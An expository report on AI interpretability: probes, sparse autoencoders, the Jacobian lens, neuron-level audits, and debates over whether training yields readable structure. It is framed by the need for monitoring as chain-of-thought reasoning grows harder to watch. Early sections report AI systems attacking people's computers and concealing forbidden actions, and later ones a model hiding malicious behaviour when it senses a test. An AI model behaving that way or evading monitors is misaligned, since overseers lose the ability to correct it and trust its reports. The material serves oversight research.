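# Whether artificial systems can develop self-maintaining internal organization worth reading, and what that would require

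## What it takes for an internal state to be readable

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained system. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, and interpretability exists because developers design only the process that adjusts those numbers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. An interpretability tool turns some of the network's numbers into a claim a person can use, such as that the system has registered a request as dangerous.

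A tool for reading a system's internal states can work only if training has produced structure in the system's numbers, that structure lasts from when the tool is calibrated to when someone relies on it, and it affects what the system does. This report uses "internal organization" to mean structure in a system's weights or activations that consistently helps produce its behavior. Weights are the numbers that training fixes and that determine how a network transforms its input, while activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much internal organization trained systems have and whether that organization must also maintain itself.

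### Why anyone wants to read internal states

The easy way to find out how a language model reached an answer is to read its chain of thought, the text in which many current models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended watching this text for signs of an intent to misbehave, and warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews the actions and reasoning text of another to stop it before it does harm. The institute's testing of models before release indicates that several of the properties this arrangement depends on are weakening.

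Anthropic's interpretability team long worked toward a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. Over the past year, according to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, it has shifted toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because more of the models' reasoning now happens without appearing in any text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The written record may not show an investigator what drove such an action.

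There is some reason to expect the trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. Reasoning without a chain of thought improves as the base model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls. This is a problem because the first and largest stage of training aims to lower perplexity. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same correlation. Better models therefore depend less on the written text, which makes it weaker evidence of how they reached their answers, though none of this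 establishes that a given model hides anything.

Lindsey's response is white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly. It could work only if unwritten reasoning leaves recognizable traces, and at least some of it seems to. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes patterns of activation in Claude, each linked to a word, that let the model work with a concept without writing it. These patterns emerged in training without anyone programming them.

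### From tokens to activations

The models in question are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network begins by looking up each token in a table and fetching a vector, that is, a list of numbers. From then on every token position has a vector of its own, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's account, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it:

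new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, it holds enough information for a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine how likely each token is to come next. One run through the layers, from first to last, is called a forward pass, and a model makes roughly 500 forward passes, one after another, to write a 500-token reply. Some designs do more computation in each pass. For example, draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends the residual stream through the same layers more than once before it produces a token.

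Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and another component works on each position separately. The network computes three further vectors from each position's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To determine how much a position draws on an earlier one, the network multiplies the later position's query by the earlier position's key, number by number, and sums the products. It converts these sums into shares that add up to one, mixes the values in those shares, and adds the result to the later position's residual stream. In "The capital of France is", this lets the position of "is" pick up information about France that its own token does not supply.

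The component that processes each position separately consists of many small units called neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The vector is part of the weights and is the same for every input, while the activation is specific to one position in one forward pass.

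When a model generates text, the text and the key-value cache carry forward from one token to the next. Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives. The software that runs the model therefore stores them for each layer in the cache and reuses them instead of running the whole text through the network again. It normally discards the rest of what it computed at earlier positions. The cache saves time but adds no information, because the network would compute the same keys and values again from the same text and weights. Deleting the cache halfway through a conversation would slow down the next token and, rounding errors aside, change nothing else.

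Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, however many conversations the model has. They include the lookup table, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, the neurons' vectors and the unembedding. When a chatbot appears to remember a user from last week, this is usually because other software saved some text and fed it back in as input. Changing the weights takes further training, which researchers call fine-tuning when they start from an already trained model and, usually, use narrower data.

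### The basic reading tools

Activations are lists of numbers, which are opaque to a human reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train models to translate them into prose. Most older tools rely on a simpler idea, called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a feature (a property of the input or of the computation) as a direction in the space of activations, and that the more of the feature is present, the further the activation lies along that direction. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is represented this way, from a weak version, in which some are. Experiments have shown that the strong version is false for some models, but the success of the tools supports the weak version.

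A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without the concept, record the activations each example causes, and train the classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming its score instead of doing the task.

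The simplest way to build a probe is to take a difference of means, and an example with two numbers per activation (real ones have thousands) shows all of it. Suppose the activations average (2, 1) over examples that contain the concept and (0, 1) over examples that don't. Subtracting gives the direction:

(2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0)

The difference between the average activation with the concept, (2, 1), and the average without it, (0, 1), points along the first axis. A new activation, (1.5, 3), has a projection of 1.5, which is how far it reaches along that direction. The averages project to 2 and 0, so the midpoint is 1. Since 1.5 is above 1, the probe classifies the concept as present. The 3 has no effect because both averages have a 1 in that place. The new activation may therefore be quite unlike any of the examples, and the probe can't detect this.

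Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe also finds only correlations. The network may never use the direction the probe finds. One way to check is steering, in which the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, for example turning (0.2, 3) into (2.2, 3), and watches whether the behavior changes as the concept would suggest.

In ablation, the researcher instead removes a component or a direction, so that (1.5, 3) becomes (0, 3), and looks at what stops working or what comes out instead. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a case found with the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an activation disposes a model to say. A model's activations sometimes encoded that it was in a test, and when the researchers ablated those representations, the model could show malicious behavior that had stayed hidden.

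All of this requires the researcher to know which concept to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small two-layer network that learns to re-express each activation as a few active items from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the activation from those items. The dictionary has to be large because networks seem to represent more features than an activation has numbers, provided that each feature is rarely active. Researchers call this superposition. The rebuilt activation loses some information. In one test that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

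Shone and Dunlap observe that SAEs, probes and steering vectors all need either a dictionary or labeled examples. Someone therefore has to fit these tools before using them, and the network may change in between. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by 1.5 along the first axis after the probe in the example is fitted, activations without the concept now average (1.5, 1), and the old probe detects the concept in a typical input that lacks it. The network still separates the two kinds of input as well as before, with averages 2 apart, but the probe makes this error because its threshold hasn't shifted with the activations.

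### Grades of persistence and spans of time

Organization can last in quite different ways, and it helps to have three grades of persistence.

- **Stored organization** lasts only because nothing changes it. The words on a printed page are like this. The ink does nothing to keep them legible, and a smudge stays a smudge. Frozen weights are stored organization too.
- **Self-restoring organization** comes back after a disturbance through the system's own processes. In a room with a thermostat, someone opens a window, the temperature drops, the heater switches on and the temperature returns. The restoring has limits, of course: if the thermostat breaks, nothing in the room will mend it.
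- **Self-producing organization** has parts that are made and replaced by the processes those parts make possible. A living cell is the standard example. Its enzymes build its membrane and help build new enzymes, and the membrane holds the enzymes close enough together to do so. Stop these processes and the cell falls apart.

The grades describe how organization lasts, which is separate from how easily anyone can read it. The printed page does the least to maintain itself, yet it is by far the easiest of the three to read. Self-maintenance might help a reader by preserving the organization through a disturbance that would have ruined a page.

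How much disturbance there is depends on how long one waits. Four spans matter for a language model.

| Span | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The residual stream, layer by layer | The weights and the text so far |
| One conversation | The text and the key-value cache, which grow | The weights |
| One training run | The weights, in a great many small steps | Usually the architecture, the network's basic design |
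| Successive model versions | The weights, and often the architecture and training data | Only what the developer carries over |

Whether a model has lasting organization depends on which row of the table is meant. The weights stay fixed during a conversation but change constantly during a training run. Activations disappear almost as soon as the network computes them, yet a probe fitted on Monday can still work on Friday if the weights have stayed frozen, because the same weights turn similar inputs into similar activations each time. Only that regularity has to last, and storage is enough to preserve it. For a probe to keep working through fine-tuning, either the training must leave the relevant direction alone or something must restore it. A probe carried over to next year's model depends on a new training run arriving at a similar arrangement, which none of the three grades guarantees.

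Whether artificial systems need self-maintaining organization before anyone can read them therefore depends on what grade of persistence a reading requires, and over what span.

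## The view that training produces readable organization

Optimists think ordinary training already produces the organization a reading tool needs. They mean stored organization, which lasts as long as the weights stay frozen. If they are right, much of the disorder that earlier researchers found inside networks came from weak tools and poor network designs.

### Features and circuits

The classic statement of this view is *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues. They had studied InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to name the objects in photographs, and they made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of a neural network, weights join features into circuits (small sub-networks that a person can follow), and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In one InceptionV1 circuit, a neuron that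 detects cars is connected to neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights favor windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so anyone who inspects them can see roughly how the network gets from parts to a car. As evidence for the third claim, Olah and colleagues pointed to neurons that detect curves, which they found in several image networks.

Awkwardly, they also reported that one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and that elsewhere the car feature seemed to disperse into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated jobs polysemantic, and superposition became the leading explanation. On this account, a network that has more features than neurons would pack unrelated features together wherever they happen not to interfere. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely as a way to undo this packing.

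In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that went viral in October 2026, Cammarata argues that he and the rest of the field misread this evidence. If the network had stored the car feature among the dog neurons, some later neuron should have read the combination back out, but none does. He knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. He and his colleagues had also found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, which he attributes to architectural problems that weak tools made look worse. When he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

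This is probably the best evidence in the essay. If a network with the same number of neurons doesn't mix unrelated things in single neurons, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the old one did. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The large ones had neurons for particular cars, while the small ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were the cause, the small networks should have combined unrelated things in the same neuron.

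The figures for language models are more tentative. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

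Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90% figure for neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures is uncertain. It depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts, how deep in the network the neuron lies, and what the auditor regards as one topic. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one topic or three. Counting only strong activations, he puts the figure nearer 97%, though from small samples.

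The same difficulty affects the most famous example, the cat-and-car neuron. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. The report also includes criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. A skeptic could add that someone who looks at two things for long enough will usually find a feature they share. A description is more credible if it predicts something its author had not already seen.

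*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tests descriptions in that way. AI agents experimented on the neurons of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy. The second model also predicted how strongly a neuron fires on each token, and substituting these predictions for the neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it where activations were high. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire harder than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

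The descriptions work best for strong activations, which seem to be the ones that matter. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in each forward pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

That figure comes from one model with an unusual design. It is a mixture of experts, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep per token if its loss may rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in absolute terms. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, and so the number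 needed grows about twentyfold:

36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20

That raises the number of neurons per token from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, however good each one is. Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, someone still has to find out how they combine, and Hilton's estimate is perhaps best understood as being about that larger job.

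### Why training would favor structure

None of this explains why training should produce anything orderly. Training only adjusts the weights to improve predictions, and a network with enough weights could just store the answers. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer that first stored the answers and then replaced them with a method for computing them.

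The task was addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because the count starts again after 112. The researchers trained the network on 30% of all pairs of numbers and kept the rest to test it. When they analyzed the trained network, they found it had learned to add by rotating around circles.

Each number *a* first becomes an angle, 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The network's lookup table stores the cosine and sine of this angle. Attention and the neurons then combine the values for the two inputs in the way the school identities prescribe:

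cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The network now has the angle of *a* + *b* without having added the numbers in any ordinary sense. Finally it gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when *c* is the right answer. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the wrapping needs no extra step. One circle would work in principle, but the margin would be small. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network used five values of *k*, and only the right answer scores 1 on all five. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's computation, its performance collapsed, while removing the others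 did no harm.

Nanda and colleagues also watched the method develop by tracking how well the network did using only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the training pairs and failed on the others. Over the next 8,000 passes, the trigonometric circuit grew alongside the memorized answers, though performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. The network started to get unseen pairs right only when the memorized part faded, in a quite sudden late jump that researchers call grokking.

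The likely reason for the switch is weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that only weights that keep helping the network get answers right stay large. Memorizing takes separate weights for each pair, whereas one formula handles all the pairs with the same weights, so weight decay favors the formula. Cammarata's optimism about much larger networks makes most sense if something similar happens in them, and a language model can't memorize every sentence it will encounter, so training pushes it to find regularities. But addition has an exact formula that the researchers could recognize, while nobody knows in advance what the formula for a good legal argument would look like, or whether there is one.

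### Whether different networks converge

If the simplest structure depends mostly on the world that the data describe, different networks should arrive at similar structure. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea. It proposes that networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper gives three reasons to expect this: fewer solutions work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better able to find a solution that works for all of them, and training favors simple solutions.

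Testing the idea required comparing networks whose activations have nothing in common, not even their length. The researchers gave pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model, then compared which items each model places close together. Suppose the three nearest neighbors of a fox are a wolf, a dog and a cat in the vision model, and a wolf, a dog and a henhouse in the language model. The lists share two of their three items, so the fox scores 2/3. The alignment between the two models is the average score over all items.

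Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models. The best alignment score was only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall reflects noise or real disagreement. The score is still well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with ten neighbors among about a thousand items.

The main later criticism is that common similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even when representations have not converged. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) showed this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffled which items belong together to estimate how much similarity arises by chance, then corrected the scores for it. Most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbors remained, but not agreement about how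 far apart they are.

A modest version of the hypothesis still stands. It supports one part of the optimists' case, that training does not arrange networks arbitrarily, because two arbitrarily arranged networks would be unlikely to place the same inputs near each other. It offers less help to someone who wants to read a network, because rotating every activation in a model preserves all the neighbors but breaks every probe fitted before the rotation.

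### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provides the most substantial evidence of readable structure in a working language model. Cammarata had asked what each neuron does. The Anthropic researchers instead looked for whatever in the activations the model could put into words, and built the Jacobian lens to find it.

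The lens improves on an older tool called the logit lens, which multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding, as if no layers remained. This works well near the end of the network, but in earlier layers the result is often gibberish because the remaining layers also change how the vector encodes information.

The researchers therefore needed to know what the remaining layers do to an activation on average. Imagine changing one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t* by a tiny amount, and recording how much every number in the final layer's vector changes, at that position and at each later position *t′*. Repeating this for each number in turn gives a table of rates of change, which mathematicians call a Jacobian matrix. (In practice calculus gives the rates directly.) The researchers averaged these tables over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary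 text:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, *t′*) / ∂h(ℓ, *t*), over all prompts and all *t′* ≥ *t*

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then, after a standard rescaling, by the unembedding W:

scores = W × rescale(J(ℓ) × h)

The result is a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the top of the list is the reading.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the unembedding scores "spider" by the first and "leg" by the second. The logit lens then reads an activation of (0.2, 3) as "leg". But if the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers, the Jacobian lens's matrix applies that swap, turning (0.2, 3) into (3, 0.2), and the lens reads "spider".

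The averaging matters just as much. In a question about legs, the representation of a spider may push the model toward "8". Over a thousand unrelated prompts, these specific effects should mostly cancel out, leaving a general tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point. Including later positions in the average lets the lens pick up words that the model could say but isn't about to say.

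An outside explainer, *J-Space* (2026), tried both lenses on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is a single prompt, but it shows that the readings aren't peculiar to Claude.

### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the lens, a lens vector. There are more of these than an activation has numbers, so a sum of enough lens vectors could reproduce any activation whatever, and a definition that allowed all such sums would be empty. The researchers define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that a few lens vectors can produce with no negative amounts:

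h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0 and *k* usually at most 25

An actual activation never has exactly this form. Its J-space component is the nearest point that does, which an algorithm finds approximately. Despite its name, the J-space is a large collection of narrow cones, one for each possible choice of *k* vectors, rather than a region or a separate part of the network.

To find the limit of 25, the researchers kept adding lens vectors at each position until the next one improved the fit by less than random directions would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25. Several vectors can belong to one idea, so 25 vectors don't necessarily represent 25 concepts, although Anthropic's public summary refers to "a few dozen concepts". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any one time across the middle layers, and one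 or two at any single layer. When the words all named animals, nearly the whole 80-word list was present after the first few items, including animals the model hadn't read yet. That looks like one concept, animals, which takes many vectors to express.

The J-space component is also small. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance of the activations (how much they differ from one another) beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* warns against reading this as 10% of the network's dimensions or information. The figure does mean that most of the variation among activations lies outside what the lens can show.

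The readings make sense only in part of the network. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, they are mostly noise until about 38. Between 38 and roughly 92, the lens shows abstract words that persist from one token to the next. After that, it mostly shows the token the model is about to produce. The early noise might be a fault of the lens, so the researchers looked for the boundary without using the lens. They gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", filling the gap with a blend of the vectors for two countries. As they changed the blend, the activation in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From around layer 38, it jumped from close to one country to close to the other, with little in between. This test didn't rely on the lens, so something in the model does seem to change around that layer.

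### What changes when someone edits it

As with a probe, the words might be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers swap concepts. They measure an activation's components along two lens vectors, exchange them, leave the rest unchanged, and let the forward pass continue. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. After the researchers swap "spider" for "ant", it answers 6, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

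The most instructive experiment in *Verbalizable Representations* used passages that never named the language they were written in. For one Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
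| Say whether the passage switches language | Notices an inserted French sentence | Notices it just the same |

Across eight such passages, answers to the first two kinds of task almost always followed the swap, while answers to the other two barely changed. In all four tasks, the model uses the fact that the text is Spanish, but apparently by two routes. One goes through the J-space and serves reports and flexible reasoning, while the other supports well-practiced skills such as writing fluently.

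The lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in all four tasks. The word wasn't guiding the text when the model continued the passage, though someone who saw the correct word in the readings could easily have concluded that it was. Claude can also break lines of text at about the right width, which requires some count of the characters, yet no number appears in the lens while it does so. If someone asks for the count, numbers appear, and swapping them changes the answer. Researchers therefore need to intervene on a concept before they can say that it drove the behavior, and an empty reading doesn't show that the concept is absent.

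In multi-step reasoning, at least, the small J-space component has most of the effect on the model's answer. In a further test, the researchers built a representation of each unspoken intermediate step without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to match in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which contained most of the variance, did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped it from feeding back into the J-space. They also tested the effect of removing the ten strongest lens vectors at every position. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on simple classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Accuracy on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written text then held what the J-space otherwise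 would.

When the researchers swapped one concept for another in sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language, the model ranked the answer matching the new concept first in only 76 of 192 attempts. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swaps worked well for countries but badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that the lens vectors for those words don't capture.

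How early the J-space appears matters to the optimists. According to Anthropic, it already exists after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text, and later training changes what appears in it. When a user mentions a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to realize the danger, the finished model's J-space contains "WARNING" while the model is still reading the message. In the pretrained model, the word doesn't appear until the reply begins.

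### Limits and refinements

The researchers describe the lens as an approximate, incomplete view of the model's actual structure. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, though they tried extensions for longer phrases. Some directions from sparse autoencoders affected the next layer more strongly than the lens vectors did, which suggests that the true directions are close to the lens vectors but not identical to them. The lens surfaced telling words in several safety audits, but the researchers don't claim that all strategic or harmful reasoning passes through the J-space. A sufficiently practiced harmful behavior might bypass it, as producing fluent Spanish does. The researchers also don't equate the J-space with the global workspace that some neuroscientists find in the brain.

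Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) presented an improved version, the J++ lens. The original gives every position equal weight in its average, though some positions contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights, which mainly discard the bad clusters. It also changes how the Jacobians are computed and filters out spurious words afterward. In their tests, it shows the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but they give no figures and ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Improvements of this kind also make the output depend more on the tool itself, so clearer words alone don't prove that training put the structure there, and comparisons with untrained networks become more important.

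The lens has brought together the two halves of the optimists' case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used it to put into words what individual neurons add to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work described only what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds "John". Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron looks like a clear case of polysemanticity, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

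Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that what it adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are more spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

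## The view that training produces disordered organization

A network could do the same job in many separate places even if its individual neurons are easy to describe. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training tends to produce networks like this. They dispute "representational optimism", the hope that good internal representations develop by themselves as developers add data and computing power.

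### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured when it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same work in different contexts. For example, a network that has one mechanism for counting bricks and another for counting apples has a fractured representation of counting. They call a representation entangled when things that should be independent affect each other. If an image generator can't change a person's hair color without changing the leaves in the background, its representations of the two are entangled.

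Kumar and colleagues' fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that training toward a fixed objective tends to lead networks away from a unified factored representation, even when their outputs are right. A unified factored representation, the opposite of a fractured entangled one, has one mechanism for each concept, uses it wherever the concept comes up, and keeps independent concepts separate. Kumar and colleagues treat this as an ideal that real networks may only approach.

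Suppose a network draws a face, and the horizontal position *x* runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. There are at least two ways to place the eyes:

unified: draw an eye wherever |*x*| is close to 0.5

fractured: draw one eye where *x* is close to 0.5, and another where *x* is close to −0.5

Both rules draw the same face, so nobody could tell from the finished picture which rule drew it. But if someone changes 0.5 to 0.6, the unified rule moves both eyes outward, while the fractured rule moves only the right eye and leaves the face lopsided.

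### Two networks for one skull

To test the hypothesis, the researchers needed a network small enough to inspect completely and a well-organized network to compare it with. They found both in Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking every pixel's coordinates and distance from the center and computing its hue, saturation and brightness. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The site then made the next generation by randomly changing the weights in the parents' networks and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from, and one lineage built this way led to a picture of a skull.

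The skull network had irregular wiring, with connections that skipped several layers. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and it got stuck in all three attempts to train a network with this wiring. Kumar and colleagues therefore converted the network into an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation. They sorted the neurons into layers by the order in which the network computes them, and wherever a connection skipped layers, they added neurons that pass its value along unchanged.

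They then gave a copy of the layered network random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the skull's color at every pixel. The skull it produces looks the same as the original. The two networks have the same architecture, so training could in principle have found the original's weights.

Since each input corresponds to a pixel, the researchers could also draw each hidden neuron's activations as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network has only 24 distinct neuron pictures, and the rest are copies passed along to later layers. In the trained network, most neurons show an irregular patchwork, and left-right symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

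The researchers also swept single weights, varying one through a range of values while holding the others fixed and redrawing the picture each time. One weight in the Picbreeder network changes how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. Sweeps of the trained network distort the skull in ways that don't correspond to any particular feature. Kumar and colleagues say they chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, and they released the full set. A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the Picbreeder apple only swings the stem around, while in the trained apple a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem.

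This establishes at least that networks with very different internal organization can produce identical outputs. Checking all 65,536 pixels would not reveal which network had drawn the skull. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a gap between observation and intervention, in which two representations can agree on everything anyone observes and still respond differently when someone changes them. The reason for the internal differences is harder to establish.

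### Objections to the comparison

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network has orderly features that lie along directions spanning many neurons rather than in single neurons. They redrew each layer along the directions in which its activations vary most, and the result was slightly more orderly but still far less orderly than the Picbreeder network. They also varied groups of weights together in random directions, and the contrast between the networks remained. A more complicated transformation could still reveal hidden order, but anyone proposing one would have to explain why almost any change to the trained network's weights spoils the skull image.

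The networks are also unusual in mixing sine waves, bell curves and other functions within a layer. A bell curve makes symmetry easy, because it has the same height at *x* and −*x*. The trained network had the same functions available, however, and didn't use them this way. Kumar and colleagues also trained networks that used only ReLU, a standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero. These too looked disordered, with skull shapes under erratic fine patterns that canceled out by the output. ReLU doesn't prevent symmetry either, since two such neurons are enough to compute |*x*|:

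|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A more serious problem is that each network learns a single image. Every pixel is in the training data, so the network gets no new inputs and can memorize the image without losing accuracy. The network that learned addition on a 113-hour clock stopped using memorized answers, probably because weight decay penalized the weights that stored them. The training recipe for the skull lists no weight decay. One picture also contains no information about how skulls vary, so it would be surprising if gradient descent had found a weight that opens the mouth.

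Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with two skulls, or eight, or trillions. At some point the network might switch to a single shared representation of skulls, or it might just accumulate more pieces. When Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted three pictures in one network in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, the order they had achieved with single pictures broke down. But a test with three pictures is weak evidence about what would happen with many examples of one kind of thing.

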